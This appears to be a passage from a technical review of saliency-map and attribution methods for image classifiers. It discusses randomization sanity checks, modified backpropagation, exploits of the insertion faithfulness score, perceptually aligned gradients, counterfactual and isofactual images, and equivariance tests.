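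For gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, the result depended on how the maps were compared. The outline of the bird remained visible after many layers had been randomized, and the maps were similar in absolute value. With the signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Multiplication by the input explains much of this. The background of an MNIST digit is zero, so the product is zero there whatever the weights are, and the digit stands out in the map of any network. The location of the bright areas therefore reflects mainly the image and gives very little information about the network.

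*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) reached a similar conclusion about Guided Backpropagation by mathematical analysis. It shows that Guided Backpropagation and a related method, DeconvNet, partly reconstruct the input image. This happens because both methods remove negative values during the backward pass, combined with the local connections of convolutional networks. The reconstruction looks meaningful to a person but is nearly the same for every class.

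### Methods that hardly depend on the last layers

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, extended the finding to a whole family of methods. Modified backpropagation methods pass a score back through the network by rules of their own instead of the chain rule. A common rule divides the score of each unit among its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions. Input $j$ receives the share

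$$\frac{\max(w_{ij}h_j,\,0)}{\sum_k\max(w_{ik}h_k,\,0)}$$

of the score of unit $i$, where $h_j$ is the input's activation and $w_{ij}$ its weight. Deep Taylor Decomposition, Excitation Backpropagation and one version of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation use this rule.

These shares are never negative, so passing a score back through many layers means multiplying by many matrices without negative entries. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, such a product approaches a matrix of rank one, which sends every vector in the same direction. Take the matrix

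$$A=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

and let $(1,0)$ stand for an explanation of "cat" and $(0,1)$ for an explanation of "dog". After one layer these become $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$, which still differ clearly. After five layers they are $(122,121)$ and $(121,122)$. Once software has rescaled the maps, nobody could tell them apart.

The same thing happened in real networks. On a VGG-16, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" in a photograph of both animals were almost identical. Of the eight modified methods that Sixt and colleagues tested, only DeepLIFT depended properly on the later layers, because its rule lets positive and negative scores influence each other. The plain gradient and methods that use it directly don't have this problem.

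The last layers determine whether the network outputs cat or dog, so a method that hardly depends on them can't explain that output. The fault lies entirely in the explanation method, because a classifier with no excessive invariance would get the same uninformative maps. One could say that these methods have an excessive invariance of their own, since they give the same map for networks that make different predictions. Adebayo and colleagues use "invariance" in this sense when they recommend checking which changes to the data or the model leave an explanation unchanged.

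### Objections to the randomization tests

If a saliency map changes when the network's weights are randomised, that doesn't prove the original map was faithful. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that randomising the weights may make the network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier, so a map could change because of the added noise, whatever it showed before. The same paper found that every method it tested that leaves gradients unmodified was sensitive to randomisation, so the test groups together methods whose maps mean very different things.

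An unchanged map is stronger evidence, but convolutional networks respond to edges even with random weights, so some similarity between two such networks' maps may accurately reflect what the networks have in common. This can't explain why Guided Backpropagation's maps stay the same while the predictions change completely.

A method can also be modified specifically to improve its test result. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) changes gradient times input and Layer-wise Relevance Propagation so that the outline of the object disappears when the weights are random. For a network trained on shuffled MNIST labels, the original method still showed the shape of a 3 and the modified one did not. That is an improvement, but the test only checks whether the explanation depends on the weights, so a method that displayed a scrambled copy of all the weights would also pass.

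Plain gradients pass both randomization tests, yet on BlockMNIST they highlight a block that the predicted class doesn't depend on. Passing a randomization test is therefore weak evidence that the regions a method highlights matter to the prediction, though failing one is still a good reason to reject the method.

### Known formulas and handwritten zeros

Raskutti and colleagues avoided the uncertainties of training by applying attribution methods mostly to the true formulas behind their data instead of to trained models. They created ten artificial datasets with 18 inputs each, 12 of them pure noise. In a dataset of nearly identical pairs, where the formula used both members, Integrated Gradients gave high scores to both. A test based on retraining would count one of the two scores as a mistake, because a model retrained without one member could use the other. In another dataset, the response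 depended on the square of an input, and a second input was a noisy copy of that square. Integrated Gradients did well by the functional standard, because the formula never used the copy.

Their comparison of maps for ten handwritten zeros is less conclusive. The plain gradient was almost blank on the images classified most confidently, and gradient times input went blank too, since multiplying a vanishing gradient by the input can't restore it. SHAP gave diffuse maps, and a variant that takes each pixel's smallest contribution instead of its average gave clearer ones. But these images contain no planted feature, so nobody knows which pixels should be bright. Only the blank maps can be clearly explained, by the small gradients of confident predictions.

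### Misleading maps with high faithfulness scores

Most comparisons of attribution methods use ordinary photographs and rely on insertion and deletion scores, which depend only on the model's output. Insertion starts with a blank picture and reveals its pixels in order of their brightness in the attribution map, brightest first. The score is the average probability of the predicted class as pixels are added, and higher is better. Deletion starts with the full picture and removes pixels in the same order, and a lower average is better.

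Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, asked what happens when someone optimises the insertion score directly. Their method, Ensemble Quantile Optimization or EQO, uses gradient descent to find masks that keep a fixed share of the image visible and raise the class's logit as much as possible. Each smaller mask lies inside the next larger one, and their average is the map. On 3,000 ImageNet photographs, a ResNet-50 gave these scores:

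| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.154 | 0.065 |
| Plain gradient | 0.257 | 0.125 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.395 | 0.117 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.563 | 0.139 |
| EQO | 0.849 | 0.207 |

EQO had by far the best insertion score, but its maps were scattered fragments. In the same table, Integrated Gradients was the best method by deletion and the worst by insertion, and EQO was the reverse, so reporting only one score can make either method look best.

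Two further tests showed that EQO's high score was misleading. In one, Zhang and McMillan ran the optimization on completely black pictures, which contain no evidence for any class. The optimization still made the ResNet-50 predict the requested class 97.1 percent of the time, so the masks must have created patterns that the network assigns to that class.

The other test looked inside the network. For each photograph, Zhang and McMillan switched off the channels that contributed most to the original prediction, one at a time, until the probability of the class had fallen by half. They then repeated the insertion test with these channels off and calculated

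$$\rho=\frac{\text{insertion score with the channels off}}{\text{insertion score with all channels on}}$$

If a map shows the evidence that the network used, its score should fall sharply when those channels are switched off. On the ResNet-50, $\rho$ was 0.433 for Grad-CAM and 0.822 for EQO, so most of EQO's score came from parts of the network that had not been important for the original photograph. Switching off the same number of random channels barely changed the scores for any method.

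The test is mainly at fault, because insertion gives a high score to any order of pixels that produces a high probability, regardless of how it does so. The classifier makes the exploit possible by confidently assigning a class to a black picture with a mask over it. As with the noise images of Salvatore and colleagues, this is not excessive invariance, because the picture doesn't belong to any real class.

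To try to close the loophole, Zhang and McMillan also added a filter, ClipGrad, that blocks any optimization step that would move an internal activation further from its value for the original photograph. With the strictest version, the ResNet-50 predicted the requested class for only 0.1 percent of black pictures, and $\rho$ fell to 0.422. The insertion score was 0.590, still slightly above Grad-CAM's.

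The internal check also has weaknesses. Switching off channels can put a network into states that no photograph would cause, and Zhang and McMillan set no value of $\rho$ above which a map counts as unfaithful. On a vision transformer, where they masked image patches instead of channels, EQO's ratio was 0.453, slightly lower than the 0.467 of AttnLRP, an established method. The ratio alone therefore didn't expose the exploit, though the black pictures did, with a success rate of 99.5 percent. Zhang and McMillan also did not try tests that fill the hidden pixels with realistic content, which may make the exploit harder to carry out.

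## Explanations that show what a classifier ignores

Some researchers have tried to improve explanations by changing the network instead of the attribution method, so that its gradients follow the content a person recognises. People prefer the resulting saliency maps, but the evidence that these maps are more faithful is weak. Other researchers have generated different images that produce the same response in the network, instead of using saliency maps. These images can show an invariance directly, but generators trained on natural images tend to show the harmless invariances and miss the excessive ones.

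### Gradients that follow the object

The gradient maps of robust networks look cleaner than those of standard networks and often trace the object. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) credits Tsipras and colleagues with first observing this, and describes two related effects. Repeatedly changing an image along a robust network's gradient for one class can produce a rough picture of that class. SmoothGrad maps, which are gradients of a smoothed network, also look sharper than plain gradient maps. Researchers call such gradients perceptually aligned.

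The proposed explanation treats natural images as a thin, curved surface, or manifold, inside the space of all possible images. Turning a gazelle's head moves a photograph along the manifold, while adding static moves it off. At any image, we can split the gradient into a part $g_{\text{on}}$ along the manifold and a part $g_{\text{off}}$ perpendicular to it. Tiny random noise $u$ changes the output by about $\nabla f\cdot u$. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, the average squared change is $\sigma^2\|\nabla f\|^2$. Noise that only moves the image off the manifold gives $\sigma^2\|g_{\text{off}}\|^2$. As the noise shrinks, therefore,

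$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]}\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{\|g_{\text{off}}\|^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}$$

The left side measures how much of the network's sensitivity to noise comes from off-manifold directions, and the right side measures how much of the gradient points off the manifold. Suppose the gradient is $(3,4)$, with the first entry on the manifold and the second off it. The ratio is 16/25, or 64 percent. If training lowers the second entry to 1, the ratio falls to 10 percent, and the gradient looks much more like a change that real images undergo.

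Adversarial training treats all directions alike, so it is not obvious why it should reduce the off-manifold part in particular. Srinivas and colleagues illustrate a possible reason with a simpler method, which adds a penalty on the gradient's length to the ordinary loss $L$:

$$L+\lambda\|g_{\text{on}}\|^2+\lambda\|g_{\text{off}}\|^2$$

A network needs some sensitivity along the manifold to distinguish the classes, so shrinking $g_{\text{on}}$ eventually raises $L$. Shrinking $g_{\text{off}}$ does not raise $L$, because no training image lies in those directions. This argument is exact for linear models, since weight decay removes any component of the weights perpendicular to the training data. The evidence that it holds for deep networks is experimental.

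Srinivas and colleagues tested ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, using an autoencoder to estimate the manifold. Standard networks were more sensitive to off-manifold noise than to on-manifold noise. Stronger regularisation steadily reduced off-manifold sensitivity, while on-manifold sensitivity stayed roughly constant. The researchers scored the gradients by comparing them with the direction in which a diffusion model, a type of image generator, would change the picture to make it more typical. The similarity rose with robustness, peaked at an intermediate regularisation strength and then declined. With very strong regularisation, the networks also stopped responding to changes along the manifold, and their accuracy fell steeply. Robust networks similarly missed the changes to the altered digits.

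### Is a better-looking map more faithful?

A gradient along the manifold can still highlight irrelevant content, because changing that content can leave the image realistic, as when grass is replaced with sand. Srinivas and colleagues therefore divide each image into a signal and a distractor, where the distractor is the largest set of pixels that together contain no information about the label. They state that the gradient of the best possible classifier is zero on the distractor. In a test on MNIST digits with a letter "A" added as a distractor, a standard network responded less to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for a robust network.

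However, the theorem needs a further condition, because in the heartbeat example the best classifier depends on the channel that records only the disturbance, even though that channel counts as a distractor. The theorem holds if the distractor is also independent of the signal within each class. Lighting that affects both an object and its background would violate this condition.

Some datasets also have no distractor. In a large collection of varied classes, even the background carries information about the label. Srinivas and colleagues accept that the best classifier's gradient might then highlight everything, so a map that isolates the object could describe such a classifier poorly. Their similarity score doesn't show whether a map should isolate the object, because a diffusion model's changes cover everything that makes a picture typical, including its background.

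Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, measured appearance and faithfulness separately. They started from the observation that maps are unstable where the gradient changes quickly. For a single-layer model $f(x)=H(w\cdot x)$, the gradient is $H'(w\cdot x)\,w$, and between two inputs it changes by at most

$$\sup|H''|\;\|w\|^2\;\|x'-x\|$$

so less curvature means steadier maps. They combined adversarial training with a smoothing block near the start of the network, which blurs each feature map, mixes the blurred maps and adds the result to the originals. Adversarial training alone concentrated the attributions on fewer pixels, but the maps then changed more for a given change in the logits. The smoothing block undid part of this damage, although in the main comparison the standard networks still did best on that measure.

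Sixty-five graduate students with experience in computer vision then rated plain gradient maps for 20 images from Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10. Bhusal and colleagues measured faithfulness with ROAD, a test that removes the highest-ranked pixels first and gives a higher score when accuracy falls faster.

| Measure | Standard | Robust | Robust with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating: enough information (1–5) | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
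| Rating: trust in the classification (1–5) | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Faithfulness, Fashion MNIST | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Faithfulness, CIFAR-10 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Accuracy, Fashion MNIST | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |

The ratings rose by about a point on a five-point scale, while faithfulness barely changed on Fashion MNIST and improved slightly on CIFAR-10. The students also trusted the classifications of the two robust networks more, although these networks made about twice as many errors as the standard one. Faithfulness improved more on ImageNette, a set of ten easy ImageNet classes, where smoothing raised the score from 0.13 to 0.19. But the smoothed network was only 66.6 percent accurate, compared with 96.3 percent for the standard one. Comparisons of faithfulness scores are also uncertain because a network's score depends partly on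 how it reacts to missing pixels, regardless of the quality of its maps.

So people's preference for a map is poor evidence that the map is faithful. And since the new maps describe a newly trained network, they can't explain the old network's predictions.

Even a perfectly faithful gradient map leaves out most of what we want to know about an invariance. According to *LeapFactual* (2025), which proposes a method for generating altered images as explanations, gradient maps show where class-related features are but not what pattern is there. A bright patch on a gazelle's head could mean the network is sensitive to the horns, fur or colour. We need to see the changed images to find out which changes the network ignores.

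### Sampling the images that share a representation

Rombach, Esser and Ommer (2020), in *Making Sense of CNNs*, generate many images for one representation. Whatever varies among the images is something that the network has discarded, and whatever stays the same is something that it has kept. The method works with any trained network and leaves its weights alone:

1. Train an autoencoder on a set of images, with an encoder $E$ that gives each image $x$ a code $c=E(x)$ and a decoder $D$.
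2. Compute the representation $r=R(x)$ in the network under study.
3. Train an invertible network $t$ that takes $r$ as a second input and converts $c$ into a vector $v=t(c\mid r)$. Training pushes $v$ towards the same bell-shaped distribution for every $r$, so that $v$ contains only what $r$ lacks.
4. Keep $r$, draw a new random $v$, run $t$ backwards and decode the result.

The sampled image is

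$$x'=D\big(t^{-1}(v\mid r)\big),\qquad v\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I)$$

and the loss for training $t$ is, up to a constant,

$$\tfrac12\|t(c\mid r)\|^2-\log\left|\det\frac{\partial t}{\partial c}\right|$$

The first term pulls every $v$ towards zero. The second stops $t$ from achieving this by squeezing all codes together.

One test, on the face recognition network FaceNet, used 250 samples for each of 100 photographs. The variation among samples grew roughly exponentially with layer depth. Samples for deep layers showed the face in different poses, as we would hope, but samples for every layer kept the person's glasses. When Rombach and colleagues edited single attributes, FaceNet's output was particularly sensitive to glasses and gender, which suggests that it may fail to recognise people who put on glasses. A saliency map that was bright around the eyes couldn't have shown whether FaceNet was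 responding to the glasses or to the eyes behind them.

Another test compared a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs with one trained on photographs repainted in other textures. When the input was only a patch of texture, the samples for the ordinary network showed complete objects of the matching class. Its representation of a patch of fur therefore seems to be much like its representation of a whole animal, which would be excessive invariance to shape. The network trained on repainted photographs did not have this bias.

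The samples look natural, but part of what they show comes from the generator. Rombach and colleagues measured image quality for AlexNet with a standard score where lower is better. Their samples scored 23.6 for the fifth convolutional layer and 27.4 for the final output, while an older decoder without random sampling scored 25.2 and 352.6. The final output contains far less information about an image than an early layer does, so the generator must supply more of the detail, and the quality score doesn't measure how much. The autoencoder also limits what can vary, since it compresses the 49,152 values of a 128 by 128 pixel image into 128 numbers.

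The choice of training images is a bigger limitation for studying excessive invariance. The sampler learns from natural photographs and draws only images that are likely given the representation. Rombach and colleagues intend this to exclude unnatural images and adversarial attacks. In natural photographs, the representation of a gazelle almost always comes with a gazelle, so the sampler will draw gazelles in various poses. Nothing in its training would lead it to draw a fireboat with matching activations, even if one exists. The method can therefore reveal biases such as the one towards texture, but a network may still be excessively invariant even if all the samples look sensible.

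### Reconstructing images from logits

Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, generate 64 by 64 pixel images from the logits $s$ of an ImageNet classifier and 120 random numbers. They adapted BigGAN, an image generator that learns by trying to fool a second network, the discriminator. The discriminator's score for an image $x$ is

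$$D(x,s)=(w_1+W_2s)^T\Psi(x)$$

where $\Psi(x)$ is a vector of features. The weights $w_1$ score how natural the image looks, and $W_2s$ scores whether it fits the logits.

At a quick glance, a person could mistake some of the reconstructions for the originals. They kept most colours, textures and backgrounds, but often lost the left-right orientation, exact positions and number of objects. Training the classifiers on mirrored and shifted photographs probably encouraged some of this loss. When four people compared reconstructions with the originals, they judged those from a robust ResNet-152 closer than those from a standard one 76.5 percent of the time. Drawing new random numbers for the same logits mainly changed pose, size and position, with larger changes for the standard network.

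The generator also showed that logits contain information about contrast that the probabilities lack. Adding the same number to every logit of the robust network changed the contrast and sharpness of the reconstruction, although softmax cancels such a shift. An image reconstructed from logits can therefore include details that do not affect the prediction.

It is doubtful that the reconstructions share the originals' logits. When Teterwak and colleagues passed reconstructions of correctly classified images back through each network, the robust network gave them the original's class only 54 percent of the time, and the standard network 49.3 percent. An image that gets a different class can't have the same logits, so about half of these reconstructions are not examples of invariance, however plausible they look. Running a generated image through the network and comparing its outputs with the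 original's would show whether it is evidence of invariance.

### Estimating features without matching them

Searching for matching images doesn't require a trained generator, but there are a vast number of candidates. Shu (2026), in *From Preimage Search to Source-Grounded Feature Inversion*, points out that the starting image, the route of the search and any preference for natural-looking pictures determine which one the search finds. Shu instead works backwards through the network from a chosen activation, using the derivatives at the original image. Derivatives alone don't give the previous layer's activations, so at each stage a linear map, fitted in advance on sample images, converts the derivatives into an estimate of those activations. A second map reduces the remaining error.

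The picture depends on both the chosen feature and the image. Setting the feature to zero gives a blank picture, and using the network's derivatives at a different image changes the result. In all 48 settings tested, intervening on the internal features ranked most favourable to the prediction lowered its margin more than intervening on random features. Shu never feeds the picture back to the network or claims that it would produce the same activations. The picture therefore shows what a feature extracted from one image, but it can't show which other images the network would treat alike.

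### Counterfactuals and isofactuals

An invertible classifier can produce images with exactly equal outputs. *Decision Explanation and Feature Importance for Invertible Networks* describes such a classifier as an invertible transformation followed by a linear classifier, so that anything we can calculate for the linear part has a counterpart among images. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, use this for a task with two classes. The network converts an image into features $z=\varphi(x)$ and computes the logit

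$$f(x)=w^Tz+b$$

whose sign gives the class. To get a counterfactual, an altered image with a different output, they move the features along $w$ and invert the result:

$$\tilde x=\varphi^{-1}(z+\alpha w)$$

Moving the features $z$ by $\alpha w$ changes the logit by exactly $\alpha w^Tw$. Moving them in any direction $q$ perpendicular to $w$ leaves the logit unchanged, because $w^T(z+q)=w^Tz$. Sixt's team uses the term "isofactuals" for the resulting images, which look different but get the same output.

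For example, let $z=(1,2)$, $w=(3,1)$ and $b=0$, so the logit is 5. Subtracting $w$ gives $(-2,1)$ and a logit of −5, which changes the predicted class. Adding $(1,-3)$, which is perpendicular to $w$, gives $(2,-1)$ and leaves the logit at 5. A series of perpendicular steps produces a row of isofactuals, where a person can see what changes while the output stays the same.

Isofactuals work on the same principle as the metamers of Jacobsen and colleagues, who kept the logits and swapped the rest of the code. Isofactuals need no separate generator, but the classifier has to produce recognisable images when it runs backwards. Sixt and colleagues trained theirs to model the images as well as classify them. A row of isofactuals shows changes along only one of the huge number of directions the classifier ignores, so someone has to choose which direction to look at.

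| Display | What it tries to keep | How well the output matches | Source of the added detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples for one representation | A layer's activations | Approximately | An autoencoder and an invertible network |
| Reconstructions from logits | All logits | Poorly, with the class changing in about half of the tests | An image generator |
| Isofactuals | One logit | Exactly, apart from rounding | The classifier's own inverse |

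### The Two4Two user study

Sixt and colleagues tested whether counterfactual images from an invertible network, rather than isofactuals, help people understand a classifier. Their dataset, Two4Two, contains pictures of two kinds of abstract animal, each made of eight blocks. "Peeky" has one pair of legs moved inwards, and "Stretchy" has it moved outwards. Colour and block shape were also related to the class, while background colour and posture were not. The invertible classifier was 96.7 percent accurate.

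The researchers randomly assigned 240 online participants to three equal groups. One group saw rows of counterfactuals. Another saw highlighted regions for automatically discovered concepts, which are patterns in the network's internal activations. The baseline group saw 50 pictures sorted into five columns by the classifier's logit, with no explanation. After watching tutorial videos and passing comprehension tests, the participants judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the classifier. The researchers excluded 48 people whose written answers showed copying or a serious misunderstanding, which left 62, 59 and 71 in the three groups.

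| Attribute | Correct answer | Baseline | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Relevant | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Animal colour | Relevant | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | Relevant | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background | Irrelevant | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture | Irrelevant | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| All five | | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

Counterfactuals did not beat the baseline overall, since the 3.7-point difference could easily be due to chance ($P=0.44$). They helped people recognise the role of the legs and the colour, but made them worse at dismissing the background. In a doctoral thesis, Sixt (2024) describes the result as only a partial improvement.

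Participants made errors about the background because they could see it change but had to judge for themselves whether the change was large enough to matter. Along a typical row of counterfactuals, the background shifted by 0.045 on the scale the researchers used, compared with 0.662 for the legs. Twenty-one participants noticed the background shift, and 12 of them concluded that the background was relevant.

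Those participants were partly right about the classifier. Altering only the background reversed the predicted class for 2.6 percent of images, compared with 3.9 percent for block shape. But changing the shape moved the logit in a fairly consistent direction, while changing the background did not. The study therefore tested whether people could identify systematic influences, and the network was not strictly invariant to any of the five attributes.

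The study can't show that counterfactuals are better than ordinary saliency maps, because no group saw such maps. The concept group saw the closest thing to them, and its written answers illustrate how highlighted regions can be ambiguous. One participant remarked that a highlighted animal could mean that colour, shape or rotation mattered, because all three occupy the same pixels.

### When an explanation should move with the image

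When an invariance is intended, we can say in advance how an explanation should behave. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, consider a network with $f(Px)=f(x)$ for every image, where the matrix $P$ describes a symmetry such as a shift. Some explanations should then be invariant, which means they stay fixed. If an explanation lists the most influential training examples or the concepts present in the image, moving the object shouldn't alter the list. A saliency map should instead be equivariant, which means it moves with the image:

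$$e(Px)=P\,e(x)$$

The plain gradient has this property whenever $P$ only rearranges pixels, as mirror images, quarter turns and shifts that wrap around the edge do. Differentiating $f(Px)=f(x)$ gives $P^T\nabla f(Px)=\nabla f(x)$, and for a rearrangement $P^T$ is the inverse of $P$, so $\nabla f(Px)=P\,\nabla f(x)$. The property fails for other symmetries. For example, if doubling every pixel value leaves the output unchanged, the same calculation gives $\nabla f(2x)=\tfrac12\nabla f(x)$, so the derivatives halve when the pixel values double.

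Methods that use a baseline also need one that the symmetry leaves unchanged. A uniform black image stays the same under any rearrangement of pixels, but a random baseline doesn't. In one example, a network gave a picture of a shirt exactly the same probability before and after a shift, yet the map from Gradient SHAP, which uses random baselines, changed in ways that the shift couldn't explain. Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that if an explanation should stay fixed under the symmetry, averaging it over all versions of the image that the symmetry produces makes it exactly invariant.

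These guarantees can disappear when the network is only nearly invariant. Crabbé and van der Schaar tracked networks whose predictions stayed almost unchanged under rotations and reflections throughout training, but whose gradients soon stopped moving with the image. Networks that had learned to tolerate shifts by training on shifted examples had a similar problem. A saliency map can therefore change a great deal even when the prediction hardly changes.

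The test also relies on the symmetry being harmless. Suppose a classifier must identify which half of a picture contains the gazelle, but gives the same answer for a photograph and its mirror image. Its gradient map will flip perfectly and get a perfect equivariance score, although one of the two answers must be wrong. Metamers are even harder to check this way. Replacing one gazelle with one specially constructed fireboat is not a rule that applies to every image, so there is no correct way for the map to change.
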